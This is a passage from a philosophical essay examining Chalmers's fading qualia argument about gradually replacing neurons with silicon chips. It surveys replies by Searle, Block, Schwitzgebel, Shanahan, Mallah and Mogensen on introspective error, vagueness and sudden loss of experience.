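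His answer therefore works best if the drift is noticeable. He has to expect that no surgeon could replace most of a brain with non-living parts and leave the patient judging and remembering much as before. That is a bold prediction about engineering, and present evidence does not settle it. The electronic neurons of 2019 and 2025 reproduce far too little of what neurons do to refute it. The findings about nitric oxide and protective spikes show that replacing neurons involves more than Chalmers describes, but they don't show that it is impossible.

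## The answer that experience fades and the person cannot tell

A theorist who ties experience to living neurons can grant that the surgery succeeds completely and still say that the patient's experience fades. She could instead say that it ends abruptly, but fading fits her view better, because each chip removes a little of what she thinks experience depends on. Her difficulty is Joe, the man with half his neurons replaced, who is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything he feels. She can deny that he is wrong, or accept that he is and argue that we should expect his error.

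### Searle's patient

In a passage that Chalmers quotes from *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagines a patient who notices her experience shrinking as silicon gradually replaces her brain. To her amazement, she also loses control of her behavior, though nobody watching could tell. When the doctors hold up a red object and ask what she sees, she wants to cry out that she is going totally blind, but hears her own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Eventually her experience shrinks to nothing, while she behaves just as before.

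This patient is right about her own experience, and only what she says aloud is false. Chalmers replies that nothing in her brain could correspond to her horror. Her amazement and her wish to cry out must correspond to something going on in her, even if it never affects her behaviour. But her remaining neurons are firing exactly as they would have at an ordinary basketball game, when they would have helped to support ordinary thoughts about it. They are doing nothing extra that could amount to panic. Neither are the chips, and Searle is unlikely to attribute the panic to silicon. Chalmers thinks it might just be plausible that a change of material could turn a few reds into blues, but turning the thought "Nice basketball game" into "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" is a far bigger change.

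The reply should convince anyone who believes that thinking depends on what the brain does. Searle's patient understands the doctors' question, remembers that she used to see, compares that with the present and plans to protest, all without any change in her brain's processing. As Chalmers says, only a very strong kind of dualist could accept this. Life-based theorists usually arrive at their view by taking the biology of the brain seriously, so few of them will want to accept it.

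Joe might also avoid being wrong about his experience by having no beliefs about it. Mallah suggests in the 2009 manuscript *The partial brain thought experiment* that a dualist could say this. The chips would gradually destroy Joe's beliefs along with his experience, and he would praise the uniforms without believing anything about them.

Mallah takes the idea from Chalmers's reply to Mark Bishop. In 2002 Bishop imagined replacing the parts of a conscious computer, one at a time, with parts that merely run through a fixed sequence of states. The original parts would have gone through the same sequence, so nothing seems to change, but the resulting machine could not have responded if events had gone differently. Bishop argued that if experience survives the replacement of neurons, it should survive this too. Chalmers answered that the process plausibly destroys the machine's beliefs bit by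 bit, so his own argument, which relies on the beliefs staying in place, does not apply.

Mallah points out that Chalmers's opponent can also deny that a silicon system has beliefs, but she has less reason to than with a wind-up machine. Such a machine cannot respond to new evidence, which is a good reason to doubt that it believes anything. But Joe would respond to new evidence just as the original person would have. For example, he might admit that a referee had been right if a friend showed him a replay. To deny that he has beliefs, the opponent must hold that belief requires living neurons, which is a much larger claim than her original one about experience.

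### Why Joe would be wrong

It seems better to admit that Joe is mistaken. He forms no new belief and feels no horror. He enjoys the game and wrongly judges that the colours are bright. Block and Schwitzgebel have argued that nobody who takes the set-up seriously should find this surprising.

Block, who replied to the philosopher Michael Tye on fading qualia in 2019, has complained that Chalmers's argument begs the question against anyone who thinks experience depends on the brain's material. This seems too hasty as a charge against the whole argument. Chalmers starts from a premise about how well conscious beings judge their own experience, rather than simply assuming that only function matters. Someone could accept that premise before ever hearing about silicon neurons.

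Mogensen reports a narrower and better objection from Block's 2023 book, *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*. Chalmers's premise covers only people with no functional pathology, and he says Joe has none because Joe's mental processes work as well as those of the person he duplicates. Block answers that the processes Joe uses for introspection, or judging his own experience, are completely misfiring, and it is natural to call that a pathology. Calling Joe healthy because his functional organization is normal assumes that health depends only on functional organization, which is what the two sides disagree about. Mogensen thinks the objection is fair and that Chalmers's argument needs a clearer and firmer premise about introspection. He would not be surprised if someone found one, since something bizarre does seem to be going on with Joe.

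The word "pathology" may not matter much. Suppose a mechanic replaces a car's fuel tank with a device that sends the fuel gauge the signal for a full tank, so the gauge reads "full" when there is no fuel. Some people would call the gauge faulty and others would say it works perfectly, but no one who knew what the mechanic had done would be surprised by the reading.

In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel (2024) describes how the same thing could happen in a brain. He pretends that introspection happens in a single module, which requests signals from other parts of the brain about what they are experiencing and forms a judgement from them. The surgeon replaces the visual area at the back of Joe's brain but leaves the module alone. When the module checks for an experience of red, the chips send back exactly the signal the neurons would have sent. Joe concludes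 that he is seeing bright red, whether or not he is. In a blog post, *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), Schwitzgebel calls this "exactly the sort of case where introspection should fail."

Schwitzgebel admits that the module is greatly simplified. A defender of Chalmers could object that it puts experience in one place and judgement in another, when the two may be much more closely connected. Perhaps whatever the module represents is what the person experiences. Replacing the visual area alone would then not change Joe's experience, and the surgeon would have to replace the module as well. But the judgements would then also be made in silicon, and they would be the same as before. So Schwitzgebel's objection to Chalmers does not require introspection to be quite as simple as he makes it.

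Schwitzgebel uses the same idea against the dancing argument, in which a surgeon flips a switch and an apple changes from red to blue without the patient noticing. He compares the patient to someone looking at a red tree through a device that turns its red light green. She will think the tree is green however good her eyesight is. If the switch instead replaces the introspection module, the patient may lack any memory or concept that could register the change. He compares this to failing to notice, after a blink, that a patch of maroon has become a slightly different maroon.

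The comparison with maroon is weaker, as Schwitzgebel partly admits. People miss small differences in shade because they remember colours only roughly, but everyone has good concepts of red and blue. The tree is a better comparison. The patient's concepts work, and she fails to apply them only because the chips send the same signal whichever colour she is experiencing.

### Trusting Joe and doubting Robot

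Schwitzgebel also argues that the fading argument is meant to persuade people who doubt that Robot, the all-silicon duplicate, has experience. Robot says at length and with conviction that he does. Anyone who believed him would need no argument, so the audience must think his reports are unreliable. But Joe gives the same reports, and the argument relies on the audience finding it incredible that Joe's are false.

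Schwitzgebel numbers the series from 0 (the original person) to *N* (Robot). It would be awkward to trust entity *N* − 1, who still has one living neuron, but not Robot. Schwitzgebel grants that if experience fades, it has probably gone well before that point, so he picks two entities close together nearer the middle, *I* and *J*. If Robot has no experience, then *J* presumably has none either, while *I* might have a little. A person who distrusts Robot should distrust *J* too, and it is then hard to see why she should trust *I*. She could extend her trust in the original person toward Robot, or her distrust of Robot back toward the original person, but the set-up gives her no basis for choosing between these or for deciding how far to go.

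The argument still fails if, as some philosophers hold, real introspection is never mistaken. A doubter who accepts this view will say that Robot doesn't introspect and only produces the words, and she can then wonder whether Joe introspects.

Chalmers has a reason to treat Joe and Robot differently. His premise is about conscious beings, and if Robot has no experience then, in a sense, there is nobody to be wrong. But the same processing, step for step, leads both Joe and Robot to judge that the uniforms are bright red. If that processing can produce the judgement without any experience, it is not clear why a faint experience of pink should make the judgement more reliable.

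Chalmers can still say that the world would be simpler if experience and judgement always went together. Schwitzgebel agrees that it would be more elegant to treat the original person, Joe and Robot alike. But the doubter already suspects that nature may be inelegant on this point. Chalmers had already argued from simplicity, and he introduced the replacement series to give a stronger argument. If Schwitzgebel is right, the fading part of that argument adds much less than Chalmers hoped. Schwitzgebel agrees with Chalmers, for other reasons, that the material probably doesn't matter, and he isn't defending a life-based theory here.

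### How wrong people can be

Chalmers presents his premise as an observed fact about people, so mistakes that people actually make could count against it. Patients with Anton syndrome make the most striking ones. They are blind, usually from damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain, yet they insist that they can see. A patient may describe the doctor's clothes incorrectly, or walk into a chair and blame the lighting.

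Joe could end up in a similar position. Mogensen considers a surgeon who replaces all the neurons that handle vision before touching any others. Many theorists who tie experience to neurons would expect this patient to hear the crowd and smell the food while seeing nothing, and to believe that he could see. Mogensen says that Chalmers must explain why such a patient is much harder to believe in than patients with Anton syndrome, who exist. (Mogensen himself avoids the case by arguing that experience cannot lose one part at a time.)

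Chalmers answers that patients who deny their blindness are no longer fully rational. When the processes that form beliefs are damaged, he says, "anything goes", and a patient might as easily believe he is Napoleon. Joe, by contrast, talks sensibly, draws reasonable conclusions and shows no sign of making things up.

That is a real difference, but it does not clearly help Chalmers. The patient who walks into a chair has good evidence that she can't see, and something must be wrong with her reasoning if she explains it away. Joe never gets such evidence. He catches the ball, sorts the jerseys correctly and agrees with everyone around him about what is happening on the court. A rational person whose evidence is all misleading will reach a false conclusion *because* he is rational, so Joe's good sense makes his error easier to understand. Anton syndrome at least shows that someone can be blind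 and sincerely believe that she sees.

Even so, nobody has found a person who reasons well and pays attention but is as wrong about their own experience as Joe is. Block himself says the cases we know give no precedent for such massive unreliability. But we should not expect a precedent, because as far as anyone knows, no surgeon has ever given a person parts that imitate the signals of an experience she is not having.

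The second kind of evidence is change blindness, people's failure to notice large changes in what they are looking at. In an experiment that Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin published in 1998, a stranger stopped a pedestrian to ask for directions. While they talked, two people carrying a door walked between them, and behind it another man took the stranger's place. About half the pedestrians went on giving directions to the new man without noticing. People also miss changes that happen slowly in front of them. This slow change blindness is perhaps closer to what happens when neurons are replaced one by one. Block and four colleagues published a study in 2024 of what people remember during it.

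Chalmers replies that his premise covers only people who are paying attention. The pedestrians were attending to the man in front of them, though perhaps more to his question than to his face. A better reply is that they could have noticed the switch. Most would presumably have caught it if someone had asked them to look carefully and remember the man's features. But Joe would never discover that his experience had faded, however carefully he looked. Change blindness shows that people notice less than they think, but not that an experience could be so completely hidden from the person who has it.

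Ordinary introspection is unreliable in other ways too. People disagree about whether they constantly feel their feet in their shoes or only when they think about them. Schwitzgebel has long argued that introspection is a poor guide to much of experience. But in a post that accompanies *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* he says that people can reliably tell by introspection whether they have an intense headache or see a bright red shape near the centre of their vision. Joe is wrong about these things. This may be why Schwitzgebel bases his objection on what the chips do rather than on the ordinary failings of introspection. A person whose introspection was excellent before the operation would be fooled just as badly.

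### Asking the patient what is missing

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed using replacement as a practical test of whether a chip can support experience. In her chip test, a surgeon replaces part of a conscious patient's brain with a chip and asks whether anything is missing from their experience. If the patient says that their vision has gone, or that music no longer sounds like anything, the surgeon can try another kind of chip. If every chip of one type causes such a loss, that is some evidence that this type cannot support experience. If nothing seems to be missing, the result is encouraging, and the surgeon can move on to another part of the brain.

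In 2021 David Billy Udell and Schwitzgebel objected that the test would not change anyone's mind. People who already think that chips can support experience don't need it, and those who doubt this will also doubt the patient's report. Suppose the surgeon puts a perfect chip in place of a region that normally produces the feeling of thirst. The chip sends the rest of the brain the signals that thirsty neurons would have sent, so the patient says that she is as thirsty as ever, even if she no longer feels thirst. The engineers need not have meant to deceive anyone, since the misleading report would follow from their success in matching the neurons' inputs and outputs. Schwitzgebel later used the same objection against Chalmers.

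Bayes' theorem, the rule for changing one's confidence in the light of evidence, makes the problem easy to see. Let *V* be the hypothesis that the patient's experience is still vivid, *F* the hypothesis that it has faded, and *R* her report that nothing has changed. Then

$$\frac{P(V \mid R)}{P(F \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid V)}{P(R \mid F)} \times \frac{P(V)}{P(F)}.$$

If the chips work perfectly, the patient gives the same report whether or not her experience has faded. Her report is therefore not evidence either way, and anyone who thought before the operation that there was a 75% chance of fading should still think so afterwards.

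If the chips are imperfect, we can learn something from the test, because the patient may report a loss. The loss could occur because the chip has the right function but is made of the wrong material, or because it fails to do what the neurons did. Only the second would ordinarily explain why she *says* something different. A reported loss would therefore be a reason to build a more accurate chip, and a completely accurate one would always pass the test.

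Chalmers says that if a surgeon performed the switching experiment on him, he would report seeing red throughout and become even more convinced that experience depends on functional organization. He considers this evidence hard to dispute seriously, though not a proof. But his opponent predicts the same report and the same growing conviction, so she can easily dispute the evidence.

### A theorist who learns the truth

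In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) asks what would happen if the patient were a theorist who denied that replacement preserves experience. He is arguing against neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which connects experience with a quantity called Φ. Roughly, Φ measures how much information a system generates as a whole, through the causal links among its parts, beyond what the parts generate separately.

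*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (Moon and Pae, 2018) points out that integrated information theory places no restriction on materials, so silicon chips can qualify as conscious and the theory is not life-based. But Tononi and Christof Koch argue that a conventional digital computer would have very little Φ even while running a perfect simulation of a human brain, because each transistor depends directly on only a few others. Shanahan infers that Tononi and Koch would expect a person's experience to fade if a computer gradually took over the work of the person's neurons.

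In Shanahan's story, tiny robots enter Tononi's brain without his knowledge. Each passes the incoming signals of one neuron to an outside computer, which works out the response and sends it back. As more neurons move into the computer, the connections between them move too, which matters because Φ depends on physical feedback loops. At the end the computer does all of Tononi's thinking. Shanahan calls the result Twin Tononi, who lectures on integrated information theory as confidently as ever.

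Someone shows Twin Tononi a scan of his head. He can doubt the scan, conclude that he is not conscious, or stop denying that function is enough for consciousness. Shanahan dismisses the first option because the scan is accurate. He thinks the second is very unlikely, since Tononi and Koch hold that their own consciousness is the one thing they are absolutely certain of, and the twin has the same certainty for the same functional reasons. So Twin Tononi must accept that function is enough. If the real Tononi disagrees, he has to say that his twin is wrong about being conscious.

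The story shows how hard it would be to believe a life-based theory about oneself, but that is not strong evidence against the theory. Suppose someone showed the real Tononi a convincing forgery of the same scan. He and his twin have the same functional organization, so he would presumably give the same speech and retract the same papers. The retraction therefore doesn't show whether Twin Tononi is conscious.

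In Shanahan's next example, someone turns Tononi into his twin, tortures the twin and then restores the living neurons, adjusted to match what the computer has learned. If Tononi and Koch are right, the twin feels nothing, but the restored Tononi will remember agony. He might say that the memories are false but still horrible to have. So Shanahan offers him $10,000 to go through it again, with the memories wiped before his living neurons are switched back on. A sincere believer should readily accept, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would.

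He is probably right, but even a fairly confident believer would be sensible to refuse. Someone who is 95 percent sure of her theory still faces a one in twenty chance of being tortured, and few people would run that risk for $10,000. The example shows that hardly anyone is certain enough of such a theory to take that bet.

Shanahan has a better argument about self-knowledge. When Tononi says that he is conscious, his high Φ plays no part in producing the claim, because nobody measures their brain's Φ before saying that they are in pain. Tononi and his twin make the same claims through matching causes, so it is hard to see why only one of them should count as knowing that he is conscious. The same argument applies to a theorist who thinks experience depends on metabolism, since she doesn't check her metabolism before saying that she has a headache.

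A theorist who holds that only living things have experience can reply that experience helps to cause the complaint in a living brain, and that a chip now plays that role in Joe's. Similarly, two people may each remember a childhood holiday, one because she went on it and the other because a hypnotist planted the memory. They may be equally sure, and neither can tell by introspection whether her memory is real, but only the first knows that she went. The reply is reasonable if the theorist can explain how experience helps to cause the complaint. Shanahan admits that functionalism also faces the problem that the person cannot tell, because people cannot introspect their brain's functional organization either.

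### Taking neurons out altogether

Mallah asks what would happen if the surgeon removed neurons and put nothing in their place. Something still supplies the cells at the edge of each gap with exactly the signals the missing neurons would have sent, so the remaining part of the brain works just as it would have inside a whole brain. As the surgeon continues, this partial brain gets smaller until nothing is left.

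Experience can't stay the same to the end of this process, and Mallah finds it implausible that it would disappear all at once. He concludes that it is lost gradually and that the partial brain has no way of noticing. If the visual areas are gone but the areas that form beliefs about experience remain, the partial brain will believe it is seeing. Mallah is a functionalist and doesn't want to defend life-based theories, but he thinks this shows that a conscious system can be wrong about its own experience in just the way Chalmers finds implausible.

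He illustrates the loss with a sum. A person with a whole brain adds 23 and 45, gets 68 and notes that she did not need to carry the one. Now suppose the surgeon removes the cells that deal with the last digits. The remaining brain works out that twenty-something plus forty-something is sixty-something, and that there was no need to carry. Signals at the edges of the gap indicate that everything is in order, so it believes it has added two two-digit numbers. The thought that 3 plus 5 is 8 is missing rather than faint.

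Mallah suggests that experience might go in the same way, becoming more and more partial, although he allows that some of it might also become fuzzy. He says a committed opponent of functionalism could apply this to the original replacement series by claiming that only the living part of the brain produces experience. Joe would then be a partial brain with silicon filling the gaps. This fits the view that experience requires living neurons better than Chalmers's picture of reds turning pink does, because it explains why Joe keeps whatever his remaining neurons contribute and loses the rest.

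Chalmers can question where the signals at the edges come from. If a computer calculates them by simulating the missing cells, the partial brain and the computer together have the full organization of a person, and he would say that the whole system has full experience. If the signals come from a recording, or match by extraordinary luck, the partial brain would go wrong as soon as it did anything unexpected. He could then repeat his answer to Bishop, that the partial brain's beliefs had been disappearing too.

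That answer is less convincing here. As Mallah points out about a similar case, the surgeon can leave the areas that support beliefs about experience intact and remove only other parts. The intact areas still respond to the signals they receive, and it would be odd to say that they had stopped supporting beliefs because those signals now came from a recording. The partial brain is therefore a fairly good example of a conscious system with a false belief about its own experience. But it is not an example of Joe, because in Joe's brain something in every gap does the missing neurons' work, and a functionalist can say that this is why he is not mistaken.

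### What the theorist gives up

A life-based theorist can accept that experience fades as neurons are replaced without contradicting anything we know about people. But she must give up self-report as evidence about the experience of anyone whose neurons have been replaced.

If such a patient says that her headache is unbearable, the theorist learns only that her brain is processing signals as it would during an unbearable headache. Her behaviour and the signals between her neurons and chips can't show whether her experience has faded, because they are the same either way. Turning her back into a fully living person and asking what she remembers won't help either, as Shanahan's torture case shows. The theorist can only count the living cells, see where they are, and work out from the theory what the patient should be feeling.

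The theory depends on people's reports. Researchers know which kinds of brain activity go with seeing or with pain largely because people have told them what they felt. Replacement would let researchers study normal function without living tissue for the first time. But a theorist who accepts undetectable fading has already decided to disregard what the patients say, so she could never learn from their reports that her theory is wrong about them.

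Another worry is that if a perfect functional equivalent of a person could lack experience, it is mysterious what experience is for and why evolution would have produced it. Moon and Pae raise this worry against integrated information theory. The life-based theorist can fairly answer that experience might have a function in a living brain even if an engineer could get the same result without it. A patient with an artificial hip can walk without the bone she was born with, but that doesn't show that the bone was useless.

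The loss of self-report also affects what the patient can believe about herself. If she accepts the theory and then learns that chips have replaced half her neurons, she can conclude that her experience has faded, as anyone might believe something on good authority. But when she looks at the court, the uniforms will still seem bright red to her, and she will have to tell herself that they probably don't look that way.

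## The answer that experience ends abruptly or has no exact end

A theorist who says that experience fades has to say that Joe sees pale colours and wrongly believes they are bright. Mogensen offers people who tie experience to the brain, or to life, a way to avoid saying this. On his account, nobody in the replacement series has a dim experience. The person at the start has a vivid experience of the basketball game, and Robot has none. For some of the systems in between, there is no definite answer to whether they have a vivid experience, like the person, or none, like Robot.

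### A bronze statue turning to gold

Mogensen starts from a theory on which experience simply *is* a certain kind of activity in neural tissue, much as water is H₂O in liquid form. Another clear, drinkable liquid would not be water, however well it quenched thirst. He then supposes that the whole experience of the game is a single pattern of activity across the brain. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has found evidence that conscious experience involves large, widely spread groups of neurons working in step. (Dehaene himself sees no reason why a simulation of this activity would not be conscious.)

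As the surgeon replaces neurons with chips, the overall pattern of activity stays the same. It only becomes less clear that the pattern is *brain* activity. It clearly is when there is just one chip and clearly isn't once no neurons are left, but the meaning of "brain" doesn't determine exactly how much of a brain has to be neural tissue.

Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it with gold, a tiny piece at a time. At some stage nobody can say whether the pedestal still holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze of Plato instead. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether Joe still has the vivid experience he started with, but he never has a paler one in its place.

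This removes the mistake that made Joe so hard to believe in. If Joe is conscious at all, he sees bright red, just as he says, and if he isn't, there is nobody to be mistaken. He will also insist that he is *definitely* conscious, which is false, but anyone who denies that Robot has experience has already accepted that Robot makes a similar error. Chalmers bases his premise about accurate self-knowledge on observations of conscious people, and nobody has observed an uncontroversial case of someone who was neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious.

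As Mogensen notes, any theory that requires a biological basis for experience can give the same reply, even if it doesn't require neurons, because whether a half-silicon system counts as biological is just as vague as whether it counts as a brain.

### Thirty places to draw the line

Mogensen uses a theory called supervaluationism to reason about vague words without contradicting himself. It holds that a vague word can be made precise in many equally acceptable ways. A sentence is true if it is true under all of them, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. A sentence can also be called truer than another if it is true under more of them.

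Shorten the replacement series to 100 cases, with the original person as case 1 and Robot as case 100. Suppose there are 30 acceptable ways to make "brain activity" precise, and that they put the last conscious case at 40, 41, 42 and so on up to 69. Cases 1 to 40 are then conscious on all 30, and cases 70 to 100 on none. "Case 55 is conscious" comes out true on the 15 that put the last conscious case between 55 and 69, and false on the other 15, so it is neither true nor false. For any case *i* from 40 to 70, the share on which it is conscious is

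$$\frac{70 - i}{30}.$$

The share drops by a thirtieth with each case, and experience disappears gradually only in this sense. A share of one half does not mean that case 55 sees colours half as bright, or that there is a 50 percent chance that it sees anything.

Now take the statement "case 55 is conscious and case 56 is not". It comes out true on just one of the 30, the one that draws the line there. The same goes for every other pair of neighbours from 40 and 41 up to 69 and 70, and for pairs outside that range the statement is simply false. So no statement naming the exact cut-off is true, and Mogensen can deny that experience suddenly disappears at any particular step. (In reality the limits of 40 and 69 would be blurred too.)

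But "there is a last conscious case" is true on all 30, since each draws the line somewhere. So it is true that there is a cut-off, but not true of any particular case that it is the cut-off. Chalmers could object that this sounds like an admission that a vivid experience ends between two neighbouring cases. A supervaluationist would answer that the statement is true only because every way of making our language precise draws a line, and that there is no jump in nature. By the same reasoning, it is true that there is a last speck of gold that ended the bronze Aristotle, though examining the metal would not reveal which one. Mogensen knows that some readers will remain uneasy, so he also argues that a sharp end would be acceptable.

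### If the surgeon starts with vision

This reply faces a problem if the surgeon replaces the patient's visual neurons first. If the patient still hears the crowd but sees nothing, he is definitely conscious and badly wrong about whether he can see, which is the situation Mogensen wants to avoid.

He avoids it by assuming neural holism, his term for the view that the parts of the brain-wide pattern that carry sound or pain produce experience only as parts of a pattern of brain activity that brings everything together. While the patient's whole pattern still counts as brain activity, the patient has the whole experience, including the sight of the uniforms. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts as brain activity, it is indeterminate whether he sees, hears or feels anything.

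This assumption comes from an older idea about the unity of experience. When someone tastes a madeleine while remembering Combray, the village in Proust's novel, there is something it is like to have the two experiences together, so they are more than simultaneous. In *Counting Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) describe a suggestion by Tim Bayne and Chalmers that this unity is top-down, meaning that the taste and the memory belong together because both are parts of one larger experience. Mogensen adopts a version on which the parts are conscious only because the whole is. Neural holism follows if we also identify the whole experience with a brain-wide pattern and its parts with parts of that pattern.

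Chalmers accepts holism himself, with some caveats, which is awkward for him. He could instead adopt a local theory such as Victor Lamme's, on which signals looping within the back of the brain are enough for visual experience. But those signals need not reach the systems that people use to report what they see, so on Lamme's theory a healthy person could have experiences that she can't accurately report. That makes Chalmers's premise about self-knowledge doubtful. Mogensen concludes that Chalmers must give up the fading argument either way, though he allows that there may be a position between the two, since Geoffrey Lee has argued against holism without relying on a local theory. Block, the best-known defender of a biological view, favours a local theory, so he can't use Mogensen's reply and has to reject the premise about self-knowledge instead.

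Mogensen denies that holism has the absurd implication that people who go blind from brain damage lose the rest of their experience as well. Their brains settle into a coherent pattern without visual information, and that pattern supports an experience without sight. The silicon patient's pattern, by contrast, still includes visual information, which the chips supply.

That answer is consistent, but it has strange consequences. While the patient still counts as having a brain, chips do the processing behind his seeing red, so someone who thinks that each experience needs its own living cells cannot accept the answer. Pain raises a harder problem. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a brain to treat severe epilepsy, and the patient remains plainly conscious and has headaches like anyone else. A later surgeon might give her a silicon hemisphere that does everything the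 lost one did. If a half-silicon brain falls in the vague range, it is then indeterminate whether she feels her headaches or anything else, even though she was definitely conscious before she received the prosthesis and none of her living cells has died since. Mogensen could say that her experience used to be a pattern in the living half and that the new pattern spans both halves. Many people will find this about as hard to believe as Joe's pale pink uniforms.

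Mogensen acknowledges a difference between his two assumptions. He thinks that rejecting vagueness comes close to begging the question against biological theories, but that one can reject holism without begging the question.

### Fainter and fainter handwriting

Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. On this view, called epistemicism, a vague word either applies or doesn't in every case. If Williamson is right, replacing one particular neuron turns a brain into something that is not a brain, and on the theory that experience is brain activity, a vivid experience stops at that replacement.

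Mogensen doesn't find this embarrassing. He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly down a page, pressing less hard each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence. The meaning stays intact as the writing fades. The faintest sentence still describes the socks as just as bright as the first one did, and after it there is no description.

Mogensen suggests that experience works in the same way. Joe's experience may be degraded even though it still presents the uniforms as bright red and yellow. Mogensen would not be surprised that Joe fails to notice. As G. E. Moore observed in 1903, a person who tries to attend to her experience of a blue sky ends up attending to the blue of the sky. If people know their experiences mainly through what those experiences present, Joe has little evidence of a change as long as his experiences present the same thing.

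The analogy shows that an abrupt end need not be arbitrary, since it comes at the point where the carrier fails. It does less to answer the worry about laws of nature. A sentence in pencil is just graphite in the right places, so no special law makes it vanish. Someone who thinks that experience is just brain activity can say that no special law makes experience vanish either. But if laws attach experience to physical systems, as Chalmers thinks, the discontinuity he objected to remains.

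The comparison also makes the theory look slightly more plausible than it is, because faint handwriting is hard to read, whereas the signals in Joe's brain are as strong as ever. A closer comparison would be a page on which someone replaces the pencil with ink, one speck at a time, so that the words stay equally black throughout. Someone would think the page ends up blank only if they already believed that sentences must be in pencil.

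### A tipping point

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, offer a different argument for a sudden end. They think philosophers too readily assume that an abrupt change must have an abrupt cause. A single neuron is a counterexample. As The Transmitter's *The missing half of the neurodynamical systems theory* explains, injecting more and more current into a neuron raises its voltage gradually, until the current passes a threshold and the cell abruptly starts firing repeatedly. Mathematicians call such a change in a system's long-run behaviour a bifurcation.

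Sebastián and Martínez illustrate how experience might do this with the equation

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = LH + H^3 - H^5,$$

where *H* is how vivid a person's experience is and *L*, the control parameter, corresponds to the number of active neurons in the brain. (Since *L* can be negative, it has to be a rescaled count and not the number itself.) Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the values at which *H* can rest. One is always zero. The highest is

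$$H = \sqrt{\frac{1 + \sqrt{1 + 4L}}{2}}.$$

At *L* = 0, vividness settles at 1.00. As the surgeon replaces neurons and *L* falls, vividness settles at 0.85 when *L* = −0.20 and at 0.71 when *L* = −0.25. Below −0.25, 1 + 4*L* is negative, so the formula has no solution and vividness can settle only at zero. Replacing one more neuron at *L* = −0.25 therefore ends the patient's experience.

Chalmers would answer that even nonlinear systems are continuous, so some intermediate case would have an intermediate value and experience would fade after all. In a note to his 1995 paper he adds that compounding continuous laws cannot produce a discontinuity. In the equation, *H* does depend continuously on *L* at any given moment after the operation, but the value at which *H* finally settles jumps from 0.71 to zero. Sebastián and Martínez say that the settled value is very often the one that matters,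 because a system spends most of its time near it.

The jump does not get rid of Joe, however. On its way from 0.71 to zero, vividness passes through 0.5 and 0.3, and at those moments the patient has a dim experience and reports a bright one. Mogensen points out that without further assumptions nobody can say whether the fall is quick or slow. The equation in fact makes it slowest when the patient has only just crossed the edge. If *L* is below −0.25 by a small amount δ, the fall takes roughly

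$$T \approx \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{\delta}}$$

units of the model's time. That is about 31 units at *L* = −0.26 and about 314 at *L* = −0.2501. If one neuron lowers *L* by a hundred-billionth and the surgeon then stops, the fall takes about a million units, which is some seventeen minutes if a unit is a millisecond and more than eleven days if it is a second. Even then *H* only gets closer and closer to zero without reaching it. The patient has also lost over a quarter of her vividness between *L* = 0 and the edge, and she would deny that as well.

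Between −0.25 and 0, zero is also a stable value of the equation, so a patient who had lost her experience would not regain it when the surgeon put the last few neurons back. Two patients with the same neurons and chips could therefore differ, with one seeing a vivid game and the other seeing nothing, because the second had once gone past the edge.

Mogensen mainly objects that nobody has given a reason to think that vividness obeys an equation of this kind. He also doubts that the jump conflicts with Chalmers's claim, which is about magnitudes. At −0.25, the abrupt change is in whether certain values of *H* are stable, and that arguably isn't a magnitude. A theorist might reply that experience *requires* some quantity to be in stable balance. That quantity cannot be *H*, since any vividness above zero, stable or not, means that there is experience, and Mogensen does not see what else it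 could be.

Neuroscience offers some support for sudden transitions in conscious brains. Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, propose that information becomes consciously accessible through a bifurcation in brain activity. But the chips in the replacement series would reproduce every such change, so a bifurcation can't explain how experience would end while the activity carried on.

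### Is the argument a heap in disguise?

A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap still leaves a heap. These premises imply that a single grain is a heap, since the grains can be removed one at a time. Philosophers call arguments of this form sorites arguments, from the Greek for heap, and they are widely distrusted. Since the replacement series also goes from one clear case to another by tiny steps, people have suspected that Chalmers's argument is a sorites argument too.

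Chalmers replies that a sorites argument works by ignoring the cases in the middle. He says his own argument accepts that there may be a continuum, then gives a separate reason for thinking the middle cases impossible, which is that Joe would be hopelessly wrong about himself. He is right, because he never assumes that replacing one neuron can't make the difference between experience and none. He leaves that possibility open for very faint experience.

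But the continuum Chalmers accepts runs from bright to dim experience, with Joe definitely conscious all along it, whereas Mogensen's runs from definitely having an experience to definitely not having it. Chalmers's claim that experience must either fade or stop leaves out Mogensen's continuum, and his example of pale colours may have helped to hide the omission. In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel remarks that seeing pink differs from seeing red in its content and isn't naturally any less of an experience. A person who sees only pale pink all day is as conscious as anyone else.

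### Whether experience can be borderline

Mogensen's reply fails if experience is never borderline, and many philosophers think it never is. On this intuition, the light of consciousness may be dim, but "a dim light is still a definite light", as *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review of Michael Tye's 2021 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, puts it. If we can't tell whether a snail feels anything, that seems to be because we don't know enough about the snail, not because there is no fact of the matter. Tye himself once thought that consciousness was vague, as *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021) recalls, but his book rejects that view.

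In 2017 Jonathan Simon tried to turn the intuition into an argument. For any ordinary borderline case, he said, one can give a description that shows a competent speaker why it is borderline. If she is told how much hair a man has and where it grows, she will see why he is neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Simon argued that no physical description does this for experience, because for any such description one can conceive of a zombie, a being that fits it but has no experience. A theorist who identifies experience with brain activity can reply that the identity of water with H₂O isn't obvious from a description of molecules either, so we should not expect a description of Joe's brain to show why his case is borderline. There are few explicit arguments of this sort, and Mogensen cites Hall's 2023 paper *Is Consciousness Vague?* as raising significant problems for them.

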